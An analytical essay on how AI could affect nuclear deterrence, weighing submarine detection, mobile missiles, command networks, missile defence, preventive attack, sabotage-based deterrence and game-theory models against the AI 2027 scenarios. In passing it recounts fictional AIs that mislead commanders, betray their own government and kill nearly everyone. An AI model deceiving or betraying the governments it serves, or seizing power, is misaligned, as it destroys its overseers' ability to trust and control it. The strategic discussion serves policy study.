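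Nuclear weapons come up again in the Race ending, mostly as part of the arms build-up. The Chinese threats that Agent-5 describes to American commanders in 2028 include an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. A footnote lists what Agent-5 might offer in return, including undersea drones, perhaps a few thousand, that track enemy submarines and attack them all at once "to neutralize a second-strike". By 2029 both countries have new interceptors and new missiles that are harder to intercept. The scenario doesn't show whether any of this would have worked, because the two AIs make their bargain first. After Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030, drones hunt down the few survivors, including sailors on submarines.

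Nuclear war comes closer in the Slowdown ending. In February 2028, Safer-3 advises the President that racing hard might lead China to go to war, possibly nuclear war, and that Beijing is already making vague threats. Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures". The President races anyway, reasoning that China may not fight and that, if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before the war goes nuclear. He turns out to be right. China still has its nuclear arsenal when the coup comes in 2030, but the missiles don't help because its own AI has betrayed it.

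In *AI 2027*, weapons that could threaten a country's second-strike capability appear only in 2028 or later, after AI has started to run factories. American and Chinese nuclear forces are still intact when the Oversight Committee votes on Agent-4 in October 2027. Committee members fear that a pause would give China the lead in AI and, with it, control over the future, but none of them mentions that China could not yet disarm the United States.

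### Submarines

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could find and destroy every weapon, disable the network through which leaders order a launch, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Sound travels farther, but only at low frequencies, and the water distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. Each can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine would ruin the attack.

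The usual proposal for finding submarines is to use AI to combine many weak signals. Sonar picks up faint noise, magnetic sensors register the disturbance from a steel hull, and radar satellites may detect a moving submarine's slight surface wake. AI could filter out the background in all of these at once, while underwater drones followed whatever it found. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and that most have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Some sensors would also have to sit in waters where the defender could destroy them. The defender can also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cited work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least another 20 years.

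*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security figures, gives a reason to distrust any estimate of 20 years. In its hypothetical, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030, so by 2040 the field has made a century of ordinary progress. The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its missiles for decades, and it could not rebuild them every time sensors improved. Before the last one first deployed, submarine detection would be fifty years ahead of where planners expect it to be when that boat retires.

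The paper explicitly avoids predicting when or whether this will happen, and its evidence that it could happen is thin. Superconducting sensors are exceptionally good at detecting the magnetic effect of a metal hull, but they need extreme cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. AI shows promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Pruet and colleagues also quote sceptics who think AI could slow science down by helping researchers make good predictions from bad theories.

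Even if AI sped up research on detecting submarines, a government would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea. If its rival had comparable AI, faster research would also help the rival hide its submarines. Submarines can change where they go, and Winter-Levy noted that Russian and Chinese ones already tend to operate near home, where their navies can protect them with their own sensor networks. Faster research is therefore most worrying if only one of two rivals has it and that country has had several years to build the sensors.

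*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes what the leader might build. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes a dense constellation of radar satellites to spot submarine wakes, and a second constellation with lasers that can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface. He concedes that the wakes are visible only in certain conditions and that the lasers need clear weather. Some part of the ocean is always under cloud, so he relies on underwater drones to track each submarine after a satellite finds it. That is close to what Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined. The Pentagon counted six Chinese missile submarines in its 2024 report on China, so a few thousand drones would provide hundreds for each. The numbers are less absurd than they first sound, but the drones would have to operate in China's home waters.

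The US Navy's success in tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s is an imperfect precedent. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy granted that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But the Soviet Union never became so vulnerable that Washington could have destroyed its whole deterrent, and it also had missiles on land.

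### Missiles on trucks

AI would probably help more against road-mobile missiles. Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals already produce more data than human analysts can read, and China parades the launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. An attacker could train a model on those images to narrow down where a truck might be, then cover the remaining area with nuclear warheads. A smaller area requires fewer warheads per truck, and Winter-Levy thought that AI might shrink the area by orders of magnitude.

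The defender's best ways to protect mobile missiles are cheap. Crews can hide under bridges and in tunnels, hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks and move in short bursts at night or under cloud. In a crisis, a government might also shoot down satellites to create gaps in the coverage. Driving faster widens the area that the attacker must hit, but it also makes an accident with a nuclear missile more likely. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's. Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI could also help the defender design better deceptions. A planner might arrange decoys so that the attacker's model reached a wrong conclusion with high confidence.

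According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), James Fearon thinks that attempts to find submarines and launchers, or to build a leak-proof missile defence, could be thwarted by countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Geist thinks some of these search problems may be too hard for any computer to solve. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far.

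### The command network

An attacker that cannot find a country's nuclear weapons might still be able to stop the order to fire them. A nuclear command and control system consists of the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders order or withhold a launch. The American system has more than 150 parts, including infrared satellites that detect missile launches, ground radars, fixed and mobile command posts, and radio links to forces.

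AI could make some parts of a nuclear command system easier to hit, such as mobile command posts on land and early-warning satellites. It makes little difference to a bunker 700 metres underground, which might survive even a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considered cyberattack the most plausible way to disrupt the system and the hardest to assess. Malware might blind early-warning systems or delay a launch order long enough for missiles to arrive.

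He also named several obstacles. Governments defend these networks more heavily than almost any others, with backups that use different software and radio frequencies, or no digital technology at all. An intruder would have to stay hidden inside the network, possibly for years, and discovery could look like the first move in a nuclear attack. The attacker also cannot test its malware on the real network, only on a model built from stolen information, so any error would become apparent only on the day of the attack.

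Pimpale is far more worried about deterrence than Winter-Levy, but also thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a launch-on-warning system outright. Under launch on warning, a country fires when its sensors report incoming missiles, before any warhead lands. Pimpale still expects AI to find software flaws that could confuse or delay the sensors. He adds that submarines could fire missiles on low, fast paths that cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, leaving the other side very little time to decide.

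Some governments have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that the country has been destroyed, and which may order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger a launch if the national command appeared to be gone. The weapons themselves are hard to hack directly. Goldstein and Salib point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that nuclear weapons are not on any network and that the basic technology dates from the 1940s and 1950s. An attack on the command network would therefore mostly delay retaliation. The attacker would still need to destroy the submarines and trucks before somebody restored the connection or acted without it.

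### Missile defence

A defence against nuclear missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track objects that travel at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. The American system would probably stop a single missile but would fail against hundreds, and the attacker can add decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. Winter-Levy mentioned American plans that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

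AI could help interceptors tell warheads from decoys. But it would need reliable training data, which rival governments would have good reason to corrupt by staging misleading missile tests. They could also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles, and a state might smuggle a bomb into a harbour or hide one in enemy territory before a war.

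Pimpale thinks that missile defence has failed because of its cost and that AI could lower that cost. In his example, an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If the interceptor cost $100,000 instead, the ratio would reverse, and a rich country could afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He expects AI to automate most of the engineering and paperwork behind military hardware and to cut the hardware's cost by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, even without advances in robotics.

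The example needs the interceptor's cost to fall a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall. That would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and decoys would still favour the attacker. His evidence for a tenfold fall is also incomplete. He examines the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to eliminate about 70 to 80 per cent of the remaining costs, which include welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale partly answers this by noting that component prices also include a lot of research. A device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a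 few thousand dollars' worth of parts. He also expects larger savings on defence products, which carry heavier paperwork. He seems right that costs will fall, and a country with much more money than its rival might not need a favourable cost ratio. But he expects the change in the mid-2030s, and the President in the Slowdown ending makes his gamble in February 2028.

### How many would survive

An attacker would need to be nearly perfect to destroy every launcher. Suppose that a country has 100 launchers and that an attack destroys each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average five launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is about 0.6 per cent (0.95^100). If the probability rises to 0.99, one launcher survives on average, and the chance that none survives is about 37 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying all 100, the attacker would need the chance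 of failure for each launcher to be no more than about 1 in 2,000.

Missile defence would improve the attacker's odds. If each surviving launcher fires a single warhead and the defence stops four out of five, a 95 per cent effective attack leaves each launcher a one per cent chance of landing a warhead. That is equivalent to a 99 per cent effective strike with no defence, so the chance that nothing lands is again 37 per cent. Decoys, or several warheads on each missile, would lower that chance.

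The weakest assumption is that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', because a single cause could disable many at once. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a cyberattack freezes the whole command network long enough for the attacker to destroy every launcher, and that otherwise the attack works as before. The chance that none survives rises to about 30 per cent, fifty times the earlier figure, although the average number of survivors falls only from five to three and a half. For AI's effect on deterrence, a shared weakness in the network therefore matters more than a modest improvement in targeting.

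All the launchers could also survive for the same reason. If the attacker uses one AI model to find all 100, there might be a 95 per cent chance that it identifies them correctly despite the enemy's deceptions and a 5 per cent chance that the same deception works everywhere. Each launcher still faces a 95 per cent chance of destruction, and five still survive on average. But the attack would destroy every launcher 19 times out of 20, and the other time the whole arsenal would survive and retaliate. A president told only "95 per cent" would not know whether to expect a few survivors, none or all. The estimate would also come from simulations, because nobody can rehearse an attack on every submarine and truck a rival owns. Lalwani doubted that a president would simply believe an AI that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's weapons were.

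Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about how much the weapons that survive a first strike matter. Most academics hold that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be so devastating that "winning" the exchange is meaningless. The American government has long pursued damage limitation, targeting the enemy's weapons so that fewer reach American cities. On that view, losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and an enemy who believes America could limit its losses will take American threats more seriously. Winter-Levy considers the choice between these views political, since no technology can determine what damage a country will accept.

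Partial improvements in targeting matter more than much of the debate allows. Even if AI never makes a perfect first strike possible, it might cut the likely retaliation from 300 warheads to five. Strategists who believe in damage limitation would then advise a US president to take more risks, and Chinese planners who knew this would have reason to build more missiles.

### The speed of the response

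All of the defender's countermeasures take time, and in the AI-safety scenarios time is short. Winter-Levy compared how fast AI turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes first, the leader might be able to strike before the rival has protected itself.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on a forum used by the AI-safety community, expects this. It argues that progress has always been slow enough for states to invest in their second strike, but that automated military research might put America years, decades or even centuries ahead. Winter-Levy replied to this line of thought that governments adopt new weapons more slowly than laboratories invent them, because they must test equipment, rewrite doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps without alerting the target. He admitted that nobody can know how long that would take,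 and Lalwani said that a very fast takeoff could substantially change the outlook for deterrence.

His distinction between visible and invisible advantages seems more useful than an estimate of speed. If a government fills the ocean with sensors or puts thousands of interceptors in orbit, its rival can see this and start to respond before the work is finished. Nobody would see America improve its analysis of data it already collects, so China might continue to rely on its trucks without knowing that an AI had learned to find them. A lead of a few months could matter here, because better analysis needs few factories. But it threatens only part of the deterrent, since the submarines would remain hidden unless America built new sensors to find them.

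### If deterrence holds, and if it fails

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, argue on the Institute for Law & AI's website that the most important question about the AGI race is whether nuclear deterrence survives it. If deterrence survives, they write, the winner will not "rule the world". If it doesn't, AGI gravely threatens international security, whoever wins. They are not convinced by Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would use sensors to find enemy weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them, though they think he could be right. Like Fearon, they warn against imagining AIs that can do anything.

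Goldstein and Salib admit that the winner of the AGI race would gain a great deal even if deterrence survived. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's existence and Russia knew that America would not risk a nuclear exchange over it. A country with AGI could therefore win proxy wars and start them more often. If America lost the race, it probably could not stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still protect its own territory. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of the others would have to depend on a nuclear power's promise to protect them. A winner that could dictate to all the unprotected states would rule a large part of the world.

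The 2030 coup in the Slowdown ending is a harder case for deterrence. The threat of a second strike deters a government if the victim would know who was responsible and still control its weapons. DeepCent-2 advises the Chinese government and runs inside its military, and it has already betrayed the Party when the protests begin. On non-nuclear routes of this kind, Winter-Levy replied that economic sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns have a poor record of coercing nuclear-armed states. That record offers only limited reassurance, because no past campaign had the help of the target's own military computers. Beijing's mistake in the story is to trust an AI that its leaders cannot check, which would have left China just as exposed if DeepCent had won the race.

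If deterrence seemed about to fail, Goldstein and Salib expect that the threatened states would do dangerous things to save it. America might let more people order a launch, so that assassinating the president could not prevent retaliation. Other governments might build their own dead hands, which would fire unless somebody sent a coded signal at regular intervals. A weak state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a global nuclear winter, which no missile defence could stop. Existing pledges to keep a human in control of nuclear launches offer limited protection because governments have not agreed on definitions or on any way to hold one another to account, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Rendall and colleagues suspect that automated launch would appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

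These precautions would make accidental war more likely even if the feared attack were impossible. Rendall and colleagues observe that unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to launch in a crisis. This strengthens Goldstein and Salib's argument, because the danger begins when leaders doubt their deterrent, whether or not AI ever defeats it. That doubt also gives the side that is behind in AI a reason to attack the other's programme early.

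Their claim that this is dangerous "whoever wins" is less secure. A new monopolist might demand tribute or annex territory, as Goldstein and Salib fear, or it might hold back, as the United States did while it alone had nuclear weapons. An American who accepts their argument could still prefer an American monopoly to a Chinese one and conclude, as Aschenbrenner does, that America should hurry. The stronger objection to racing is that, before anyone has won, the side falling behind may attack because its weapons still work and its leaders believe they soon won't.

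*AI 2027* reaches that period in February 2028. Safer-3 has listed a compromise with China among the President's options, but he chooses a strategy meant to defeat a regime that has hundreds of nuclear warheads. A more realistic China would do more than make vague threats. It would send its missile trucks out of their garrisons and its submarines to sea, and it might shorten the chain of command for a launch. American satellites would detect much of this within days. The President might race anyway, and the coup might still follow. But the advisers and Oversight Committee members he consults before choosing would have photographs of the dispersed missiles, and some of them might urge him to seek the compromise.

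## Sabotage, preventive attack and the escalation ladder

The escalation ladder is the series of steps from a dispute to full-scale war, each more violent or risky than the last. Sending missile trucks out of their garrisons is one such step. Herman Kahn, a physicist who became a nuclear strategist at RAND, gave the idea its best-known form in his book *On Escalation* (1965). His ladder had 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side may yet mean its threats, to a "spasm" war, in which both fire everything they have. He placed six thresholds, or firebreaks, among the rungs to mark widely recognised lines that states hesitate to cross. They included the first use of a nuclear weapon and an attack on a superpower's home territory, which he called the central sanctuary. Kahn thought states could skip rungs, stop or climb down. He listed so many rungs because he wanted leaders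 to see the range of options between giving in and destroying the world.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that some limits hold better than others because they are easier to recognize. Enemies who cannot negotiate can both see the difference between no nuclear weapons and one, but nothing marks the difference between three and four. He also doubted that leaders control every step toward war, and compared the brink to a curved slope on which a person may slip without choosing to jump. A president who cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still go a little further down the slope and hope that the other side loses its nerve first. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks this idea describes the AI race well, because AI agents that attack other systems on their own can add to the risk without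 any leader deciding to.

### The steps in AI 2027

The confrontation in AI 2027 begins in February 2027 with the theft of Agent-2, ineffective American cyberattacks in response, and military moves around Taiwan. The next violent step is only planned. In August the White House asks the Pentagon to prepare a physical attack on Chinese data centres as a last resort. Some officials in Beijing want to send people into an American data centre to steal the newer weights, and others want action against Taiwan. In October the Oversight Committee hears that sabotaging DeepCent would probably require physical strikes, which seem extreme. In the Slowdown ending the cyberattacks resume and work better. They slow DeepCent by about 25 per cent in December and 40 per cent by February 2028, partly by disrupting its chip supply, staff and electricity.

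Spying belongs near the bottom of the ladder, because governments do it constantly and rarely treat it as an act of war. Troop movements around Taiwan resemble Kahn's "show of force", his fifth rung. Bombing the Tianwan zone would cross the firebreak against attacking an opponent's home territory. American planning goes from failed hacking to an attack on the Chinese mainland, with little except tighter export controls in between. Washington could have accused China publicly, expelled diplomats, imposed sanctions on anyone who handled the stolen model or demanded that Beijing delete it, but AI 2027 describes none of these steps.

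The moves around Taiwan have a related problem. Both sides make them to show they are serious, but neither attaches a demand. A threat of the kind Schelling studied tells the other side what to do, or stop doing, to end the danger. Without a demand, moving forces adds risk and gives neither side a way to remove it.

Both endings also leave out accidents, such as an incident between ships or aircraft that neither government could contain. If forces operating close together around Taiwan had a 2 per cent chance of such an incident each month, the chance of at least one would be about 22 per cent over a year (1 − 0.98^12) and about 38 per cent over two years. The 2 per cent is only an assumption, but a much smaller monthly risk would still add up over a military build-up that lasts into 2029, as it does in the Race ending.

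The speed of events in the story could excuse some of these omissions, but the two governments could pull back their ships without pausing any research, and nobody suggests it. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, delay helped both sides. President Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the Soviet missiles, but he chose a naval blockade, which gave Nikita Khrushchev time to think. When a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, Kennedy held back the retaliation his military expected. By September 2027 in the story, a week's delay means losing a year of algorithmic progress, so a leader might well skip the steps that take time.

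Kahn's order of rungs also fits attacks on data centres badly. He put attacks on a superpower's homeland above first nuclear use because he expected wars to begin abroad and move inward. In an AI race the most valuable target is already on the mainland, and conventional missiles could destroy it. Recent fighting suggests that such an attack might stay conventional. In May 2025 nuclear-armed India and Pakistan struck each other's territory, including air bases, for four days and then agreed to a ceasefire. In June Ukrainian drones hit Russian long-range bombers at their airfields, and Russia did not reply with nuclear weapons. None of these targets was as important to its owner as Tianwan is to Beijing in the story. By August 2027 the zone holds 60 per cent of China's AI-relevant compute, and because it stands at a nuclear power plant, a badly aimed missile could release radiation.

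Adding the missing steps would probably change the story, but it is hard to say how. A collision at sea in the summer of 2027 might frighten the governments into talks, or it might persuade two more members of the Oversight Committee that it is too risky for America to stop using Agent-4. Either way, by October officials would have been handling a military crisis with China for months, and the committee's decision would no longer be mostly about the technology.

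### Deal, fight or surrender

AI Futures Project argues that the race to superintelligence leaves the losing side only three outcomes. The leading country builds a decisive advantage, the others press for a deal, and if they don't get one they may go to war "rather than 'effectively surrender'". Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, imagines America three months ahead and China deciding whether to "lie down and die" or do something dramatic, such as striking American data centres. In the best case, he sees this as an opening for a deal.

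The claim that the race ends in war, a deal or effective surrender is hard to refute, because "effective surrender" can cover almost anything that is neither a war nor a deal. It is weaker as a claim about what a lagging state must do in any particular month. In the scenario, from February to November 2027, China steals a model, protects its main site, trains its own successors and asks for talks. It could also have made its nuclear forces harder to destroy. These options don't remove the danger of attack, but an attack has to look better than all of them, not just better than surrender.

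A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. In simplified form, a leader comparing such an attack with doing nothing would attack if

s × p × L > C

where p is the chance that the rival will gain dominance if nobody stops it, L is the loss that this would bring, s is the chance that the attack prevents it, and C is the cost of attacking. Let s be 0.4, L be 100 and C be 20. A leader who puts p at 0.3 gets 12 on the left side and does not attack. A leader who puts it at 0.9 gets 36 and does. With these numbers the decision changes when p passes 0.5.

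In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary understands by November 2027 that American AI could easily overthrow his government. Evidence suggests that real leaders are less convinced of such a threat. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see no approaching moment of deep strategic disadvantage and expect the competition to be gradual. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, which would make them complacent about rogue AI but also less likely to attack. They expect this to change if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. If leaders became convinced only in the last weeks before superintelligence, the period in which they might attack would be short.

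The other terms matter as much as p. Both superpowers have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, so C must include the chance that the war becomes nuclear. If that chance is 5 per cent and nuclear war is rated 500 on the same scale, C rises from 20 to 45. The left side cannot exceed 40 even when p is 1, so an attack never makes sense. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They add that a state might still accept some risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as they think America did over Cuba. A leader who regards American domination as no better than nuclear war would also set L at 500, and the left side would then exceed 45 once p reached 0.23.

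The chance that an attack works also changes over time. Early in the race, a rival's programme is small and badly protected, but nobody knows whether it will lead to dominance. Later its importance is obvious, but its owners have hardened the sites and copied the models. Suppose that s falls from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2 while p rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9. With L at 100 and C at 20, the left side is 18, then 24, then 18, so the leader attacks only in the middle period, when the danger is believable and the target is still vulnerable. *AI 2027* roughly follows this pattern, since China's site is already isolated when the Americans first try to sabotage it.

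Governments have faced decisions of this kind over nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy was so worried about China's first bomb that he told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Moscow would help prevent it or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that an attack would probably only delay the programme and that a Chinese bomb would not change enough to justify the risks. In terms of the inequality, officials judged both s and L to be low. That September President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb in October. The bomb used enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium, which suggests officials were right to doubt how much they knew about the target. In 1969, during fighting on the Chinese-Soviet border, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear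 sites but did not carry it out.

The preventive attacks that went ahead were against states without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That supports the view that a rival's nuclear weapons prevent such attacks, but China had none in 1964 and was not attacked. None of these governments believed that a rival was about to gain permanent control of the world, and Rendall and colleagues note that states which feared a rival's decisive advantage have historically resorted to preventive war. The cases show that leaders demand good odds before they attack, but are weaker evidence of how leaders would act if they thought that waiting meant the end of their state.

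RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that raise or lower the risk of such an attack and applies them to AGI. In his newsletter Import AI, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summed up its answer to whether the race makes war more likely as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". He concluded that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, while keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. Scenario writers face the same choice. In the example above, a persuasive story that raised a leader's estimate of p from 0.3 to 0.9 would turn restraint into attack. The argument for publishing anyway is that the same belief makes a leader willing to give up more for a deal, as the General Secretary does when he offers unprecedented concessions.

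### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance in AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical damage to data centres. Governments would not rush to build superintelligence because they would expect an attack, much as fear of retaliation kept the superpowers from starting a nuclear war. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands and staying competitive.

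*AI 2027* cites *Superintelligence Strategy* in a footnote at the point in December 2027 where China considers going to war to get a mutual slowdown. MAIM, the deterrence regime described in that report, requires the country that is behind to be able to stop the leader. But in the scenario, America is ahead and is also the more effective saboteur, because the country with more compute can run more hacking agents.

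Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's commentary on the proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A government that expected an attack would also have a reason to hurry, since reaching superintelligence first might let it prevent the attack. Mazarr has since restated their main objections.

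They also see no obvious point at which to strike. In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the multiplier on OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. China could call any of these a bid for dominance. Striking at 3 would mean starting a war over faster research at one company, but by 50 it would probably be too late. Even a clear line would be useless unless the other side could tell when somebody had crossed it. Rehman and colleagues doubt that intelligence on AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and they expect each side to watch the other with near paranoia.

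Covert sabotage is hard to attribute because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. An attack that engineers mistake for a software fault deters nobody, and their government may retaliate against an innocent rival if they mistake a fault for sabotage. A saboteur who announces the attack avoids both mistakes but loses the protection of secrecy and moves up the escalation ladder.

Supporters of MAIM can answer some of these objections. An attacker might not need to hit hundreds of targets if most training happens at a few sites, and in *AI 2027* the Tianwan zone holds more than half of China's compute. Threats with vague limits also worked during the Cold War, when Washington never specified exactly what it would do if Soviet troops entered West Berlin. And governments may sabotage each other whether or not anyone recommends it, in which case it would be better to have some agreed rules.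 In April 2025, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of superintelligence, set out the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

Mazarr's best objection is to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, and surviving forces guaranteed a reply. Under MAIM, the side that strikes first gets what it wanted, the end of the rival's programme. States therefore have a reason to act quickly in a crisis rather than wait, as they could under the nuclear balance. A MAIM supporter can say that the attacker's own data centres could be attacked in return, but a state that is far behind has less to lose.

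### Riding out an attack

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies an idea from nuclear planning to AI. A nuclear force "rides out" an attack when it can absorb the first blow and still reply. The paper recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to leave leaders with more options afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

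The inequality shows why this might help. If resilient data centres cut the attack's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.2, the left side is 18 even for a leader who puts p at 0.9, which is below the cost of 20. Better defences against the winner's weapons would also lower p and L, because a lead in AI would then be less likely to bring dominance.

Making AI facilities more resilient can slow research, however. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, along with active defences, hardening and spare capacity. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's training centres must exchange weights quickly, and the company keeps those connections open after the theft because closing them would slow its research too much. Spreading the work over more sites would make that problem worse. A company with a two-month lead may refuse to slow down, and a government that believes in a decisive strategic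 advantage may allow this.

Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, adds restraint and reassurance to resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new abilities in ways that look like preparation to subjugate others. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI and invest enough to keep pace. Mazarr concedes that promises alone won't mean much between countries that trust each other so little.

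His confidence rests partly on his view of the technology. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and a usable product. If this is right, neither side will ever have to strike or lose everything. But this amounts to rejecting the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027*, so it doesn't show that the governments in the story behave unrealistically given the AI they face. Under the story's assumptions, a promise not to attack wouldn't reassure Beijing much, because the General Secretary fears how America will use its lead. The American President cannot easily bind himself or his successors to hold back once America is far stronger. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might itself help states make binding commitments. Consensus-1 is such a device, and in the Race ending it kills nearly everyone.

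### What the game theory assumes

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models America and China as players who can cooperate with or sabotage each other. It starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while if only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Whatever its rival does, a country gains one point more from sabotage than from cooperation, so both choose sabotage and end with 1 each. Root finds the same pattern. Economic growth is highest when both countries cooperate, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. He then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and possible pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the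 competition worse.

Kluth gives the usual view that players who meet repeatedly can settle into stability, as the superpowers did in the Cold War, because each can punish the other's betrayal later. That depends on the victim keeping the ability to punish. If one round of sabotage or one breakthrough can leave a country too weak to respond, it has less reason to be patient. Something like this may explain Root's result for repeated play, which is surprising at first. But when Root includes growing shared risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI, conditions for cooperation can appear.

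Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared danger may not stop a race that has already begun. His full model runs in continuous time and treats deployment as an irreversible investment under uncertainty, but a simplified version carries the main idea. Let V be the value of deploying AGI first, S the value left to the loser, I the cost of deploying, q the chance that the deployed AGI causes a catastrophe and D the cost of that catastrophe to each country. If the rival is going to deploy anyway, the two choices are worth

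going first: (1 − q)V − qD − I

going second: (1 − q)S − qD

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a country goes first or second, so it cancels when a leader compares the two. The gain from going first is (1 − q)(V − S) − I, whatever the size of the catastrophe, D. If V = 100, q = 0.5, I = 10, S = 0 and D = 1,000, going first is worth −460 and going second −500, so each country races, although both would get zero if nobody deployed. If D were 10,000, the gain from going first would still be 40. Tan calls the conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In his model, a worse catastrophe makes this region larger, and smaller disasters along the way do not slow anyone down.

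D cancels only if it is equally likely on both lines. Suppose a leader thinks the rival would be a little more careful, with a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 50. Going second is then worth −450, which beats −460, and the size of D matters a great deal. Leaders may be more inclined to think their own side is the careful one, which makes racing look better still. But in the Slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, most of the committee decides that its own AI is too dangerous to use, which suggests that catastrophe has not cancelled out of their reasoning.

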